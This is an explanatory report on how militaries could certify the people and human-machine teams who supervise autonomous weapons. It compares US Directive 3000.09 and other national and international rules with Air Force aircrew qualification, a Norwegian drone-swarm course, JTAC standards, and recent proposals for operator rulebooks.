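# Certifying Operators and Human-Machine Teams Before They Use Autonomous Weapons

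## Autonomous weapons, their operators and the rules that bind them

Certifying the operators of autonomous weapons would mean testing the people who supervise these weapons and letting only those who pass use a specific weapon for specific tasks. Air forces already do this with pilots. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. Navies and armies have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down other missiles, and cheap drones with onboard software are now adding to the range. Governments check the machines with tests and legal reviews, but they have less detailed rules for the people who operate them. Those rules call for training and mostly don't specify how to check whether it worked.

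The operator activates, directs or supervises the weapon. The commander authorises its use and may be far from the operator's screen. Specialists use the term "human-machine team" for people and partly autonomous machines doing a task that depends on both.

### Semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

Much of the American debate uses the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

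A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier locks on to a particular tank and fires, and the missile steers itself to the target. The weapon's software may find and track possible targets, rank them and time the shot, so long as a person decides which ones to attack. The department defines "specific target group" narrowly, so that it includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a certain model. A drone that its crew sends out to destroy any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, even though people chose the model.

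An *autonomous* weapon picks the individual target itself. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a small drone that circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and crashes into their source. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

*Operator-supervised* weapons are autonomous weapons that must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire, while a sailor at a console can order it to stop. The definition covers only the weapon's controls, so a Phalanx meets it even if the sailor is asleep.

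*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions do need an update, because the push to put AI into weapons has exposed how little agreement there is on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Official statements support this to some degree. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. When asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop. These statements can both be true, since the doctrine describes the future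 and the official described the present. But if the doctrine is a fair guide, more soldiers will monitor actions that machines initiate instead of starting each action themselves.

In a hypothetical example, a crew of two supervises four armed drones from a ground station. Their commander has authorised attacks on certain military vehicles inside a bounded area. The drones search the area on their own, and before each attack, the attacking drone notifies the crew of its target. The attack goes ahead unless the crew stops it.

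The drones are operator-supervised autonomous weapons because they attack unless the crew vetoes it. They would be semi-autonomous if the crew had to choose each vehicle before a drone could fire. A distracted crew would then miss a target, but under the veto design it may fail to stop a drone from killing the wrong people.

### Machine, person, crew and unit

Officials could approve any of four things before these drones fly a real mission. Arguments about "certification" often go wrong because people use the word to mean different ones.

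The most developed approval process is the one for the machine itself. Engineers check that the software meets its specification, testers run the weapon in realistic conditions, and lawyers review whether a state may lawfully use it. The tests define the weapon's operating envelope, the conditions in which it has been shown to work.

Approval of the person concerns one named operator. Can she read the notices, spot a wrong one and stop the attack in time?

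Crew approval covers the two operators working together with the drones. Two people who would each do well alone may fail as a pair, for instance because each assumes the other is watching the third drone. They also need an agreed way to divide the work when two notices arrive at once.

The unit is the squadron or company that supplies the crews, including its maintainers, intelligence staff and commander. Even a unit with excellent operators can load an outdated map of hospitals.

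None of these approvals can replace another, and the machine's approval depends on the operator's. When testers measure how often an operator-supervised weapon hits something it should not, the errors that the operator catches during the test don't appear in the result. The measured error rate therefore applies to the weapon only when it is supervised by someone of roughly her skill. If a less skilled crew takes over, the error rate is unknown, even though the weapon is still approved.

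The military uses three terms for an operator's readiness that outsiders tend to confuse. *Qualification* is the status of someone who has completed the required training and passed the evaluation for a system or task. *Certification* is a formal decision by an authorised official that a named person or crew may use a named system for named tasks. *Currency* means having done the task recently enough to continue without retraining. Suppose a sergeant finishes the drone course in March and passes its final evaluation, which makes her qualified. In April her squadron commander signs a paper certifying her to supervise four specific drones against vehicles only. If she then spends the summer at a desk, by September she may have lost currency while keeping her qualification, and she would need refresher sessions before her next mission.

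### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American directive rests on one general standard, that a weapon's design must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not quantify "appropriate". Most of its 24 pages deal with the machine, but several of the duties it sets concern people.

The duty that matters most here belongs to the heads of the military departments, the commander of Special Operations Command and the directors of the defence agencies. They must certify that operators "have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures). The training is meant to ensure that operators exercise human judgment and use the weapon with care, under the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

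The United States already requires its military services to certify operator training, but on a plain reading they need only certify that it took place. They need not test or name individual operators, and one signature could cover a thousand of them. The duty also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, including fire-and-forget missiles that armies issue in large numbers, which suggests that the drafters had ordinary weapons training in mind rather than an examination like a pilot's.

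The directive also requires the services to establish training, and review it periodically, so that both operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. But only operators must be certified. The officer who decides where the four drones may search for targets, and for how long, needs training but no certificate, which is odd because her decision settles much of the outcome in advance.

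Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber, must use these weapons in a way consistent with the weapons' testing, certification and operator training. This is the closest the directive comes to forbidding a commander to give the drones to an untrained crew. The directive covers the training of crews and units only in a general provision, under which the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness oversees training policy, including the collective training of units and staffs.

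The senior review is a further check. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development and from three before fielding. At the later stage, the officials must verify, among other things, that the training and controls have been shown to let operators and commanders exercise judgment, and that both groups have adequate training and use it. This review, at least, requires someone outside the service to examine how it prepares its people, though the officials assess the training programme rather than individual operators.

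Many supervised weapons never reach that review. The department exempts operator-supervised weapons that attack only equipment and that defend crewed vehicles and vessels, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks. It also exempts those that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. A Phalanx-type gun is exempt, but the four drones are not, because they search for targets. Even for the drones, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Under either the exemption or the waiver, the services must still certify that operators have had training. That limited duty is therefore the main safeguard on the human side for the exempt weapons, which are the ones that sailors and soldiers supervise today.

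The directive does require "workforce certification processes" for one group, the department's staff who test and verify the weapons.

Critics and insiders agree that the 2023 text revised the November 2012 policy without remaking it. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the changes were not radical and that the text was an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns such weapons raise. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, described the 2023 text as the first major policy update since 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators". Under both versions, designers may therefore assume a trained operator, though how sound that assumption is depends on the military services.

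The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is probably still in force in December 2026, and its replacement is probably late. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an update to the directive and orders a review every year. The next day Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, still described the 2023 directive as the current one. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No reissued directive appears to have become public since then, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon had changed its targeting doctrine that spring without telling anyone.

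It is unclear how a replacement would affect operators. The paragraph ordering the update mentions rapidly evolving AI and respect for the chain of command, but not operator training. The memorandum as a whole favours speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as telling agencies to adopt AI faster and revoking certain Biden-era restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that it revoked Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. A replacement could still impose a stricter duty on training, because a government that wants to field weapons sooner may find it easier to rely on the operator than on long machine tests.

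### Australia, Britain and the international texts

Australia set out its approach in a 2019 working paper for the UN talks, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Australia argues that human control need not depend on any single moment because it builds up in layers over a weapon's life, from the legal framework and the design through testing and legal review to the limits that commanders set for a particular operation. Training and certification are among these layers, so the operator's qualifications count as part of the system of control alongside the machine's tests, an idea only implied in the American directive. The paper explains to diplomats how Australia's forces keep control of weapons, but it does not specify what a drone crew would have to do to be certified.

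Britain's rules focus first on the AI system. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI across British defence, including office software and weapons. It works largely through the organisations that buy and run the systems, which must appoint senior officers responsible for AI and manage the risks. For people, it builds on ethical principles the ministry published in 2022, one of which is that the relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. Understanding is a better target than training, because a person can complete a course without gaining it. But the directive creates no licence for operators, and an organisation that takes the principle seriously must devise its own way to check their understanding.

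The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023 and more than fifty states have since endorsed, comes closest to describing what the training is for. Under the declaration, states should train both the operators who use military AI and the commanders who approve its use to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to rely on it. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. An examiner could test for this bias, but the declaration is not binding and the endorsing states took on no duty to do so.

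United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Its group of governmental experts agreed in a 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and give its human operators appropriate training and instructions. The group's chair has since circulated successive drafts of a possible agreement, known as the rolling text. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, which could be that of a binding protocol. The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity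 and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, explains that most states wanted a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. An international duty to train operators is therefore possible by the end of 2028. No one has yet proposed an international duty to examine them, and diplomats have spent most of their effort on which weapons to ban.

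### What the rules leave open

Under Directive 3000.09, the military services certify the training they provide. The directive does not require anyone to examine a crew, whether from inside or outside its unit. A squadron that is short of crews may therefore also be responsible for declaring its own crews ready.

The directive also leaves open the standard that operators must meet. It tells the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the machine, but it contains no threshold for the operator, such as a share of wrong notices that she must catch or a time within which she must stop an attack. Yet its definition of a weapon's failure lists human error and faulty interaction between human and machine first among the causes.

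A flow chart in the directive shows what happens when a weapon does not pass the senior review: "Do not develop or field the system." The chart has no equivalent box for an operator who cannot do the job.

It would be unfair to make too much of these omissions, since a directive that covers the whole department is rarely the place to set pass marks. The services write the detailed rules for pilots in their own regulations. They could do the same for drone crews under the existing duty, but the directive does not require them to.

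Recent pressure has mostly been to approve machines faster. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, many of which are well suited to operator supervision. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the changes. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers are to issue interim permissions where tests indicate low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department later put out a corrected copy. The memo also includes a good principle about people, that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which takes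 the right personnel and training. But the deadlines are for the paperwork on the machine, and a commander who wanted to apply the principle would still have to decide for herself what "can use it" means.

Suppose, finally, that one of the two operators, in a simulator, lets a drone attack a farm lorry that the software has mislabelled as a rocket launcher. He took the course, so the service's certification that he was trained remains true. Commanders can always remove an operator from a crew, but Directive 3000.09 does not require his commander to do so, to record her reasons if she does, or to warn the next unit he joins.

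## How military aircrew earn and keep a qualification

US Air Force pilots face a stricter system than did the operator who let a drone attack a farm lorry. If an examiner sees an equally dangerous error on a test, the examiner fails the pilot and tells the squadron commander as soon as possible. The commander must then take the pilot off combat-ready status, and the pilot flies under supervision until passing another test.

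Two U.S. Air Force manuals contain the general rules. *Air Force Guidance Memorandum to AFMAN 11-202 Volume 1, Aircrew Training* (U.S. Air Force, 2024) updates the training rules, most of which date from 2019 and may have a newer edition by now. *Aircrew Standardization and Evaluation Program* (U.S. Air Force, 2021) covers testing. It still appears to be in force, since the grading manual for the E-11 communications aircraft, issued in April (U.S. Air Force, 2026), relies on it. Other aircraft have similar manuals that give the exact manoeuvres and tolerances.

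### From flying school to combat-ready

A lieutenant who has just finished pilot training and is headed for a fighter squadron starts with *initial qualification training*, normally at a formal school. It prepares her for the basic duties of one crew position on one type of aircraft, regardless of her future unit's mission. A State of Oregon job notice for an instructor pilot lists the usual content: handling the aircraft throughout its flight envelope, aerobatics, instrument flying, formation flying, landing patterns and in-flight emergencies.

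If a student falls behind, the school reviews her progress and recommends either more training or a formal process that may end her flying career. Under the U.S. Air Force training manual, her future command may call her back early for an emergency, but not to spare her the consequences of poor performance. The rule presumably exists because commands short of pilots have tried to recall struggling students for that reason.

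*Mission qualification training* comes next and teaches her to do her unit's job with the aircraft. Once she has completed both stages, she is *combat mission ready* as long as she stays proficient in the unit's combat mission. A colleague who is qualified in only part of the mission is *basic mission capable* and must normally be able to reach full qualification within 30 days. Someone who has completed only the initial stage has *basic aircraft qualification*, which means he can fly the jet but isn't ready for combat.

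The same division would suit the crew with the four drones. An operator might launch them, move them and read their notices without a mistake, and still be unfit to supervise attacks on vehicles near a town.

### Written examinations and the checkride

The Air Force evaluates basic flying and mission skills separately, though an examiner may combine the two in one session. It also evaluates pilots on instrument flying and new instructors on teaching, with a real student if possible.

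To earn her basic qualification, the lieutenant must score at least 85 percent on both an open-book and a closed-book exam. Most aircraft also have a few emergency drills that the crew must know by heart, which aviators call "boldface" because the flight manual prints them in bold. She must score 100 percent on these, although she needs only the right actions in the right order, not the exact words. She must also show an examiner how she would handle emergencies, either in a simulator, in the air or by talking through them. If she fails a written exam, she flies under supervision until she passes a retest.

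The crew member then takes a checkride, a flight or simulator session in which an examiner tests her against a written standard. The examiner grades each area of performance Q (qualified), Q- (qualified, but with limited knowledge or marginal performance) or U (unqualified). Critical areas, which include airmanship, safety and flight discipline, are graded only Q or U. The standard's tolerances assume smooth air, and the examiner overlooks a brief deviation if the crew member corrects it promptly and it endangers nobody.

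The examiner then gives the whole evaluation one of three levels:

| Level | What the examiner saw | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Performance within the tolerances, with any faults small enough to settle in the debriefing | She is qualified |
| Q2 | Safe performance, but at least one fault that needs further training | She is qualified, but must complete the training and demonstrate the result |
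| Q3 | Unacceptable safety, performance or knowledge | She is unqualified, loses her ready status and must pass a new evaluation by the end of the third month after the failure |

A single U in a critical area means a Q3, however well the flyer did otherwise. An operator who supervised nineteen attacks perfectly but let the twentieth hit an ambulance would score 95 percent on a simple count, but a system like the Air Force's could still fail her.

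A failed evaluation restricts an aircrew member only as far as necessary. The examiner must specify which phase of flight or task needs supervision and what would end the restriction. After failing a mission evaluation, she may normally still do basic flying on her own but needs a supervisor for mission tasks. Similarly, a drone operator who failed to notice a mislabelled lorry could keep moving drones between bases on her own but have a supervisor beside her during attacks.

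### Expiry, surprise tests and removal

The lieutenant's evaluation expires at the end of the 17th month after the month in which she passes it. If she passes on 9 October 2026, she has until 31 March 2028, and she normally takes the next one in the last six months of that period. Her squadron commander may give her up to three more months for certain reasons, such as a deployment or a medical grounding, and more senior officers may give up to six, but they may not add one extension to another. If she misses the final date, she loses the qualification.

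Aircrew must also stay current, which means having recently done the tasks listed in the manual for their aircraft. The intervals vary. Flight surgeons, the doctors who fly with crews, lose their currency after 60 days without a flight. A crew member whose currency lapsed less than six months ago must show an instructor, or sometimes another supervisor, that she can still do each overdue task. After six months, a lapse in certain tasks makes her unqualified.

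The longer a pilot has gone without a qualification, the more retraining the U.S. Air Force requires. A pilot returning from a desk job after less than 39 months without a qualification must complete the overdue training, do anything else the squadron commander orders and take a new evaluation. After 39 months the pilot must also take a formal course, and after eight years the longest version of that course. The first threshold is 51 months for people coming from another flying job, presumably because they have kept their general flying skills.

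Commanders can also order evaluations without notice. The crew learns of the test only when it begins its normal preparation for a mission, or later, so the commander sees something closer to an ordinary day's work. This would be useful with supervised weapons, because an operator who knows she is being tested will watch the screen closely. The examiner then learns little about how she watches it on a quiet night in the third week of a deployment.

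A commander may also withdraw or reduce a qualification without any test, for example after a breach of flying discipline, even if no examiner saw the incident. Misconduct on the ground counts only when it directly affects the commander's confidence that the person can operate safely, such as a serious lapse of judgement. The person must stop using the qualification from the day the commander starts the process of withdrawing it. The Air Force also suspends people from flying if they fail to maintain their qualification for reasons within their control.

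### Who the examiners are

Air Force commanders choose examiners from the most experienced instructors, and most examiners must remain qualified to teach. They may test only the tasks for which they are themselves qualified or certified, unless the manual for the aircraft makes an exception.

The U.S. Air Force separates the two roles mainly through the chain of command. Each flying group, which usually contains several squadrons, has an evaluation office whose chief reports directly to the group commander. A squadron's evaluation chief normally reports directly to the squadron commander. Neither chief therefore has to report a training failure to a boss who manages the training. After a failed checkride, a different examiner should conduct the retest.

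The evaluation manual does not give a reason for this arrangement, but a likely one is that an instructor who has taught a student for months has a stake in the result, because a failure reflects on the teaching. He may also grade what he knows she can do instead of what she did that day. And the Air Force uses the results to judge its training, which would not work well if instructors graded their own students.

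The arrangement leaves examiners dependent on the unit, however. The squadron commander appoints the squadron's examiners, formally rates their chief's performance, and also needs crews for upcoming missions. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest that Directive 3000.09 does not rule out for autonomous weapons. To limit it, the Air Force lets its major commands send outside examiners and have an examiner tested for objectivity. A reviewing officer and a final approving officer also complete each evaluation form along with the examiner. The written tolerances probably help most, because an examiner who wants to be lenient has to record a false observation.

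### Training and grading crew coordination

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain worked on a landing-gear problem. Other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not get him to act. After accidents like this, airlines and then air forces began to teach *crew resource management*, which covers how to divide tasks, share information, and challenge a colleague who is making a mistake.

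The Air Force requires ready aircrew to train in crew resource management, and its examiners grade it alongside flying and systems knowledge. So a pilot who flies accurately but ignores a crewmate's warning can lose marks. Emergency training also covers coordination, such as the order in which crew members eject from an aircraft with more than one ejection seat.

The U.S. Air Force defines an aircrew evaluation as an assessment of individual capability, and its general manual creates no certificate for a particular pair of crew members. This is practical because squadrons change their crews all the time and could hardly examine every combination. But an examiner sees how a crew member works with only one colleague on one day. If that colleague is outspoken, the test may not show how the crew member works with a shy one.

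### Remotely piloted aircraft

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone. Its two crew members sit in a ground station that may be thousands of kilometres away. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The sensor operator controls the cameras and the laser that guides some of the weapons to their target.

The U.S. Air Force largely carried its aircrew system over to the crews of remotely piloted aircraft. Its rules explicitly require sensor operators, as well as pilots, to pass written examinations. Its training manual removes some requirements that don't apply on the ground, such as parachute training and practice in escaping from the aircraft before a first flight. The rest of the structure remains, including initial and mission qualification, grades, expiry and requalification. Evaluations can also take place in simulators, which can closely resemble a remote crew's real workplace.

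The MQ-9 is the best evidence that an air force can qualify people who operate a weapon entirely through a screen, but it is less helpful on autonomy. The mission evaluation must reflect the type and difficulty of the tasks in the unit's real mission, which for an MQ-9 crew include finding a target and attacking it. The four-drone crew would instead have to judge targets that software had found and stop mistaken attacks. An excellent MQ-9 crew might do this badly because it has had much less practice at interrupting decisions than at making them.

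The US Navy chose a similar route for the MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft that refuels other planes. A 2021 U.S. Naval Institute article described a new group of warrant officers who would operate it after a shortened flight school and earn the same "Wings of Gold" as naval pilots. The article also proposed adding training with autonomous aircraft to flight school and later courses, so that aviators would know these machines before they encountered them in combat.

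### Small drones

Standards are looser for small drones. *Flight Standards for UAS in the National Air Space* (Nelson, 2020) reported that the military tested small-drone operators in writing, with few or no flying tasks. The Army had standards for the four-pound Raven, but Nelson, a retired Army helicopter instructor who wrote a training manual for one of the Army's larger drones, judged them far weaker than those for crewed aviation. The war in Ukraine has since made small drones much more important, and the rules may have changed.

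Nelson wanted each practical test to specify a task, the conditions for doing it, and a detailed standard for success. In one of his examples, the operator flies the drone along a line while rotating it in full circles. He conceded that nobody is likely to need this maneuver on a mission, but it is meant to make basic control automatic, so that the operator notices an emergency sooner and does not have to work out which way is left when the drone is facing her.

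Nelson's remarks on automation matter more for autonomous weapons. When software flies the aircraft, services can lower the standard and pass more people, and human flying errors decline. But operators may become complacent and lose track of how the software works. An operator who enters a height above the ground where the system expects a height above sea level can send the aircraft into a hill. Nelson therefore wanted operators of pre-programmed drones to be examined as well, on the software's limits and on what the aircraft will do if it loses its radio link.

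### The Norwegian course

Norway has tried something close to an examination for a human-machine team. *Certifying Unmanned Systems* (Stensrud, Berby and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-day course that ran from 29 January to 2 February 2024. Candidates from special operations units learned to operate Valkyrie, a group of cooperating drones that one operator can control. The drones are used for surveillance and are not weapons themselves. They can search an area without a radio link, follow a moving object and combine bearings from two aircraft to locate a target for artillery.

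Candidates had to study the operator's manual before they arrived. The first day covered flying a single drone within sight and an introduction to the simulator. On the second day, the teams learned to set up the swarm, fly it beyond their view and handle emergencies in the simulator. On the third, they added missions, night flying and some theory about how the machine works internally and why that matters to the operator. On the fourth, they did more simulator work, covered maintenance and took a preliminary examination. They took the final examination on the last day.

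Theory, including its examination, took eight one-hour lessons. Each team had four hours in the simulator and three hours of real flying, including both flying examinations. Flying took up about half of the course time, theory 30 percent and the simulator 20 percent. Since each team flew for only three hours, the teams must have taken turns, and one purpose of the simulator was to give the waiting teams something useful to do. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that such a course last at least five days.

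The preliminary examination took about an hour per team. Each team had to watch two intersecting roads while searching an area. One candidate was the *mission operator* and the other the *vehicle operator*, and they swapped roles halfway. They could command the drones directly or program the mission in advance, and had to allow for wind and for ice on the aircraft. They launched one drone, then two more. When a drone found something, a voice announced it over a loudspeaker.

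Because the two teammates swapped jobs, the examiners could see how each person did in both roles and how the pair handed over work. A drone squadron could easily do the same. Every team had the same mission, but the weather changed during the afternoon and made it harder for the later teams. An examiner would need either a simulator or an explicit allowance for wind to compare those candidates fairly.

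To pass, a candidate had to show good understanding and operate the system safely and responsibly, which included soundly assessing the risks to the flight. The aim is reasonable, but the standard is vague compared with the Air Force's tolerances. Stensrud and colleagues do not report how many people took the course or how many failed, and their evidence consists mostly of observation, interviews and written feedback. They also work for the research institute that developed Valkyrie and wrote its operator's manual. The course therefore shows that a military can teach and examine teams on a drone swarm within a week, but not that those who passed could then operate it better than soldiers who had only practised.

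### Joint terminal attack controllers

Armed forces also certify some people who don't fly aircraft or fire weapons themselves. A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) works near the front, directs aircraft that attack close to friendly troops, and clears their pilots to release weapons. If the JTAC confuses two buildings, the pilot may bomb the wrong one even though the bomb lands where it was aimed.

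American services and many of their allies certify these controllers individually under a shared standard. A candidate completes a recognised course, controls attacks under supervision and passes an evaluation. The long-standing minimum is 12 supervised controls before certification. To stay current, a controller has needed at least six controls every six months, some of them in particular conditions such as darkness, and a new evaluation about every 18 months. Revisions of the standard may have changed these numbers. The US Air Force draws many of its controllers from its special warfare force. *Air Force Special Warfare Standardization and Evaluation* (2022) sets out that force's separate evaluation programme.

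A controller can clear attacks one by one. He can also use what doctrine calls Type 3 control, in which he clears an aircraft to make several attacks within a single engagement, under restrictions he sets, and keeps the power to abort. In that mode his job is closer to the drone crew's than a pilot's is, because he approves a limited set of attacks, someone else carries them out, and he has to notice when one is going wrong.

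The comparison is limited because a controller instructs a trained pilot, who can question an odd instruction or decline to attack when the scene below does not match the description. Software may have no equivalent safeguard, so a drone operator might need a harder test than a controller, even though their formal powers are similar.

### What gives a qualification its force

Each Air Force qualification applies to one named person. The lieutenant's evaluation folder records her tests in chronological order, so a new commander can see that she once failed and why. Directive 3000.09 does not require such a record for the operator of an autonomous weapon.

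The qualification also applies only to a named type of aircraft. A pilot who passes the basic evaluation on another type loses the earlier qualification unless her command has approved her for both. Even generals may normally stay qualified on only one type, and those with only a basic aircraft qualification must fly with an instructor.

A written standard makes crews' test results comparable. The group's evaluation office looks for trends across all its tests. If many crews fail the same task, the office recommends a remedy and checks that it worked. A squadron with autonomous weapons could use the same method to learn that an on-screen notice is confusing, which one operator's failure would not prove.

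The expiry date may matter most when a unit is busy. A pilot's permission to fly ends after 17 months unless someone acts to renew it, so even a busy commander has to deal with the question. The directive sets no such date for an operator's training certificate. A pilot's permission can also be withdrawn early if a problem can't wait for the expiry date. The weakest part of the system is the examiner's independence, and a military that copied the Air Force should probably use examiners from outside the squadron.

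The effect of these rules on flying is harder to establish. Nelson credits them with almost a century of dependable pilots, but engines, navigation and air traffic control also improved over that period. Air forces are unlikely to run a controlled experiment, because it would mean sending some pilots into combat without a checkride.

Tests also cover only a small part of what can happen in the air, so qualifying a pilot is largely a decision to trust her judgement when something goes wrong that nobody rehearsed. The U.S. Naval Institute article describes a naval aviator's wings as a symbol of institutional trust in the individual's ability. Under Air Force rules, the examiner settles the final level by judgement rather than by formula, and a commander may ground a pilot for a bad decision that had nothing to do with her flying skill.

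That trust is harder to extend to the operator of an autonomous weapon, because she may not know that anything has gone wrong. An engine fire sets off a warning, and the examiner can watch how the pilot responds. But a drone may send its operator the same notice whether it has found a real rocket launcher or mistaken a farm lorry for one.

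## Proposals to certify operators and human-machine teams

Nobody appears to have published a complete scheme for examining the people who supervise autonomous weapons. Several partial proposals exist, many from people with military experience, but they differ on what an official should approve. Some would test the operator or the staff who plan the attack. Others would certify the weapon instead, on the grounds that people are unlikely to stop a machine in time, however well they are trained.

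### A mistaken order in Afghanistan

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from an order he gave in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. He had been in a firefight for twenty hours, and radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the platoon and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

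Ramos, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, concludes that a person should keep making such decisions, even though the person in his story got it wrong. He concedes that software might have changed the outcome if it had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, but he wants it only to inform the decision. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little is ambiguous. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hurt, hiding or planting a bomb, and he believes telling these apart takes a kind of judgement that AI structurally cannot supply.

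The claim about structure is hard to test, but the case for examining operators doesn't depend on it. If the software misjudges the child even occasionally, and an operator has the power to stop the attack, it matters how well she uses that power.

The episode also shows what an examination could miss. Ramos had elite soldiers, air support and working radios, and presumably everyone involved had passed the Army's tests. His sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see an enemy. The crew with the four drones could be misled in the same way if two drones reported the same rocket launcher, since both run the same software.

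If Ramos is right that terrain makes so much difference, a certificate should specify the surroundings as well as the weapon, because an operator who has shown that she can supervise attacks on ships at sea may still be unable to supervise attacks in a town.

### Search's manual for commanding autonomous aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed US Air Force jets meant to fly with crewed aircraft and take direction from them. Major Greg Search, who had earlier examined MQ-9 pilots, was the first Air Force pilot to operate one, the YFQ-42A. Search (2026) argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that the Air Force lacks guidance on a basic part of the operator's job, deciding whether a machine that does something odd has found a good solution or gone wrong.

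He draws on flight tests in the autumn of 2025. On the first live flight with the programme's shared autonomy software, the aircraft had to hold an altitude and speed inside a marked area of the map, and the software had to work out which way to turn to stay inside it. An ordinary autopilot could have done this with fixed rules. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, so Search ordered it onto a heading the team had chosen beforehand, which reduced the risk of a collision. The team also had an expert on call, but a pilot in combat would have no expert to ask and might not have a safe heading ready.

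As a test pilot, Search instinctively stops any behaviour he did not expect. That worked well on that flight, but he thinks it is a bad general rule. If software follows written rules, an action that nobody programmed is probably a fault. But an agent, his word for software that has learned its behaviour through training, may find a workable solution that the operator hadn't thought of. If she cancels every action she doesn't understand, the Air Force gains little over using remote-controlled drones.

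Suppose an aircraft is patrolling a rectangular area and one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly. The agent might stop following the boundary and cut across the corner to cover more ground, which could be an improvement or an error. Search wants a manual that helps the operator tell whether such a change is an improvement or an error, and that applies to every aircraft using the same control software.

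The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a person. An agent that trained on close air support in a rectangular area might do better on a different mission in a rectangular area than on close air support in an irregularly shaped one. The manual would also express the risk as a probability. Simulator runs would show how reliably the agent performs each task, and operators would have to consider whether the sensor data in combat is as good as it was in training. The manual would also treat the operator's attention as part of the risk. Search says he could manage perhaps hundreds of aircraft on fixed patrols but could land only one with a joystick, and that a fighter pilot racing to an interception might give one command every five minutes.

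The probabilities would change how a crew thinks about several machines at once. If a drone stays inside an irregular boundary in 97 percent of simulator runs, one drone looks fairly safe. With four drones and independent errors, the chance that at least one strays is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 percent. But drones with the same software may well make the same mistake at the same moment. Straying would then happen on fewer occasions than that figure suggests, but several drones would stray together, which would be much harder for two people to handle.

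Search rejects three easier alternatives. The first is for senior leaders to tell units how to use the aircraft, but he thinks the people who use them in combat should decide what is valuable. The second is for aircraft manuals to tell crews to expect the unexpected, which is too vague to help. The third is for the Pentagon to amend Directive 3000.09, which he considers the wrong place for such fine detail. The Air Force already publishes manuals for missions that involve several aircraft types, such as flight testing and patient evacuation, and his would be another. Combat aircrew would have the final say on how his manual classifies tasks.

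This proposal is for a rulebook, which would have to come before an examination. Instructors could teach from it, and an examiner could check whether it allowed a risk that an operator accepted. *Search* does not describe a test, a pass mark or a certificate.

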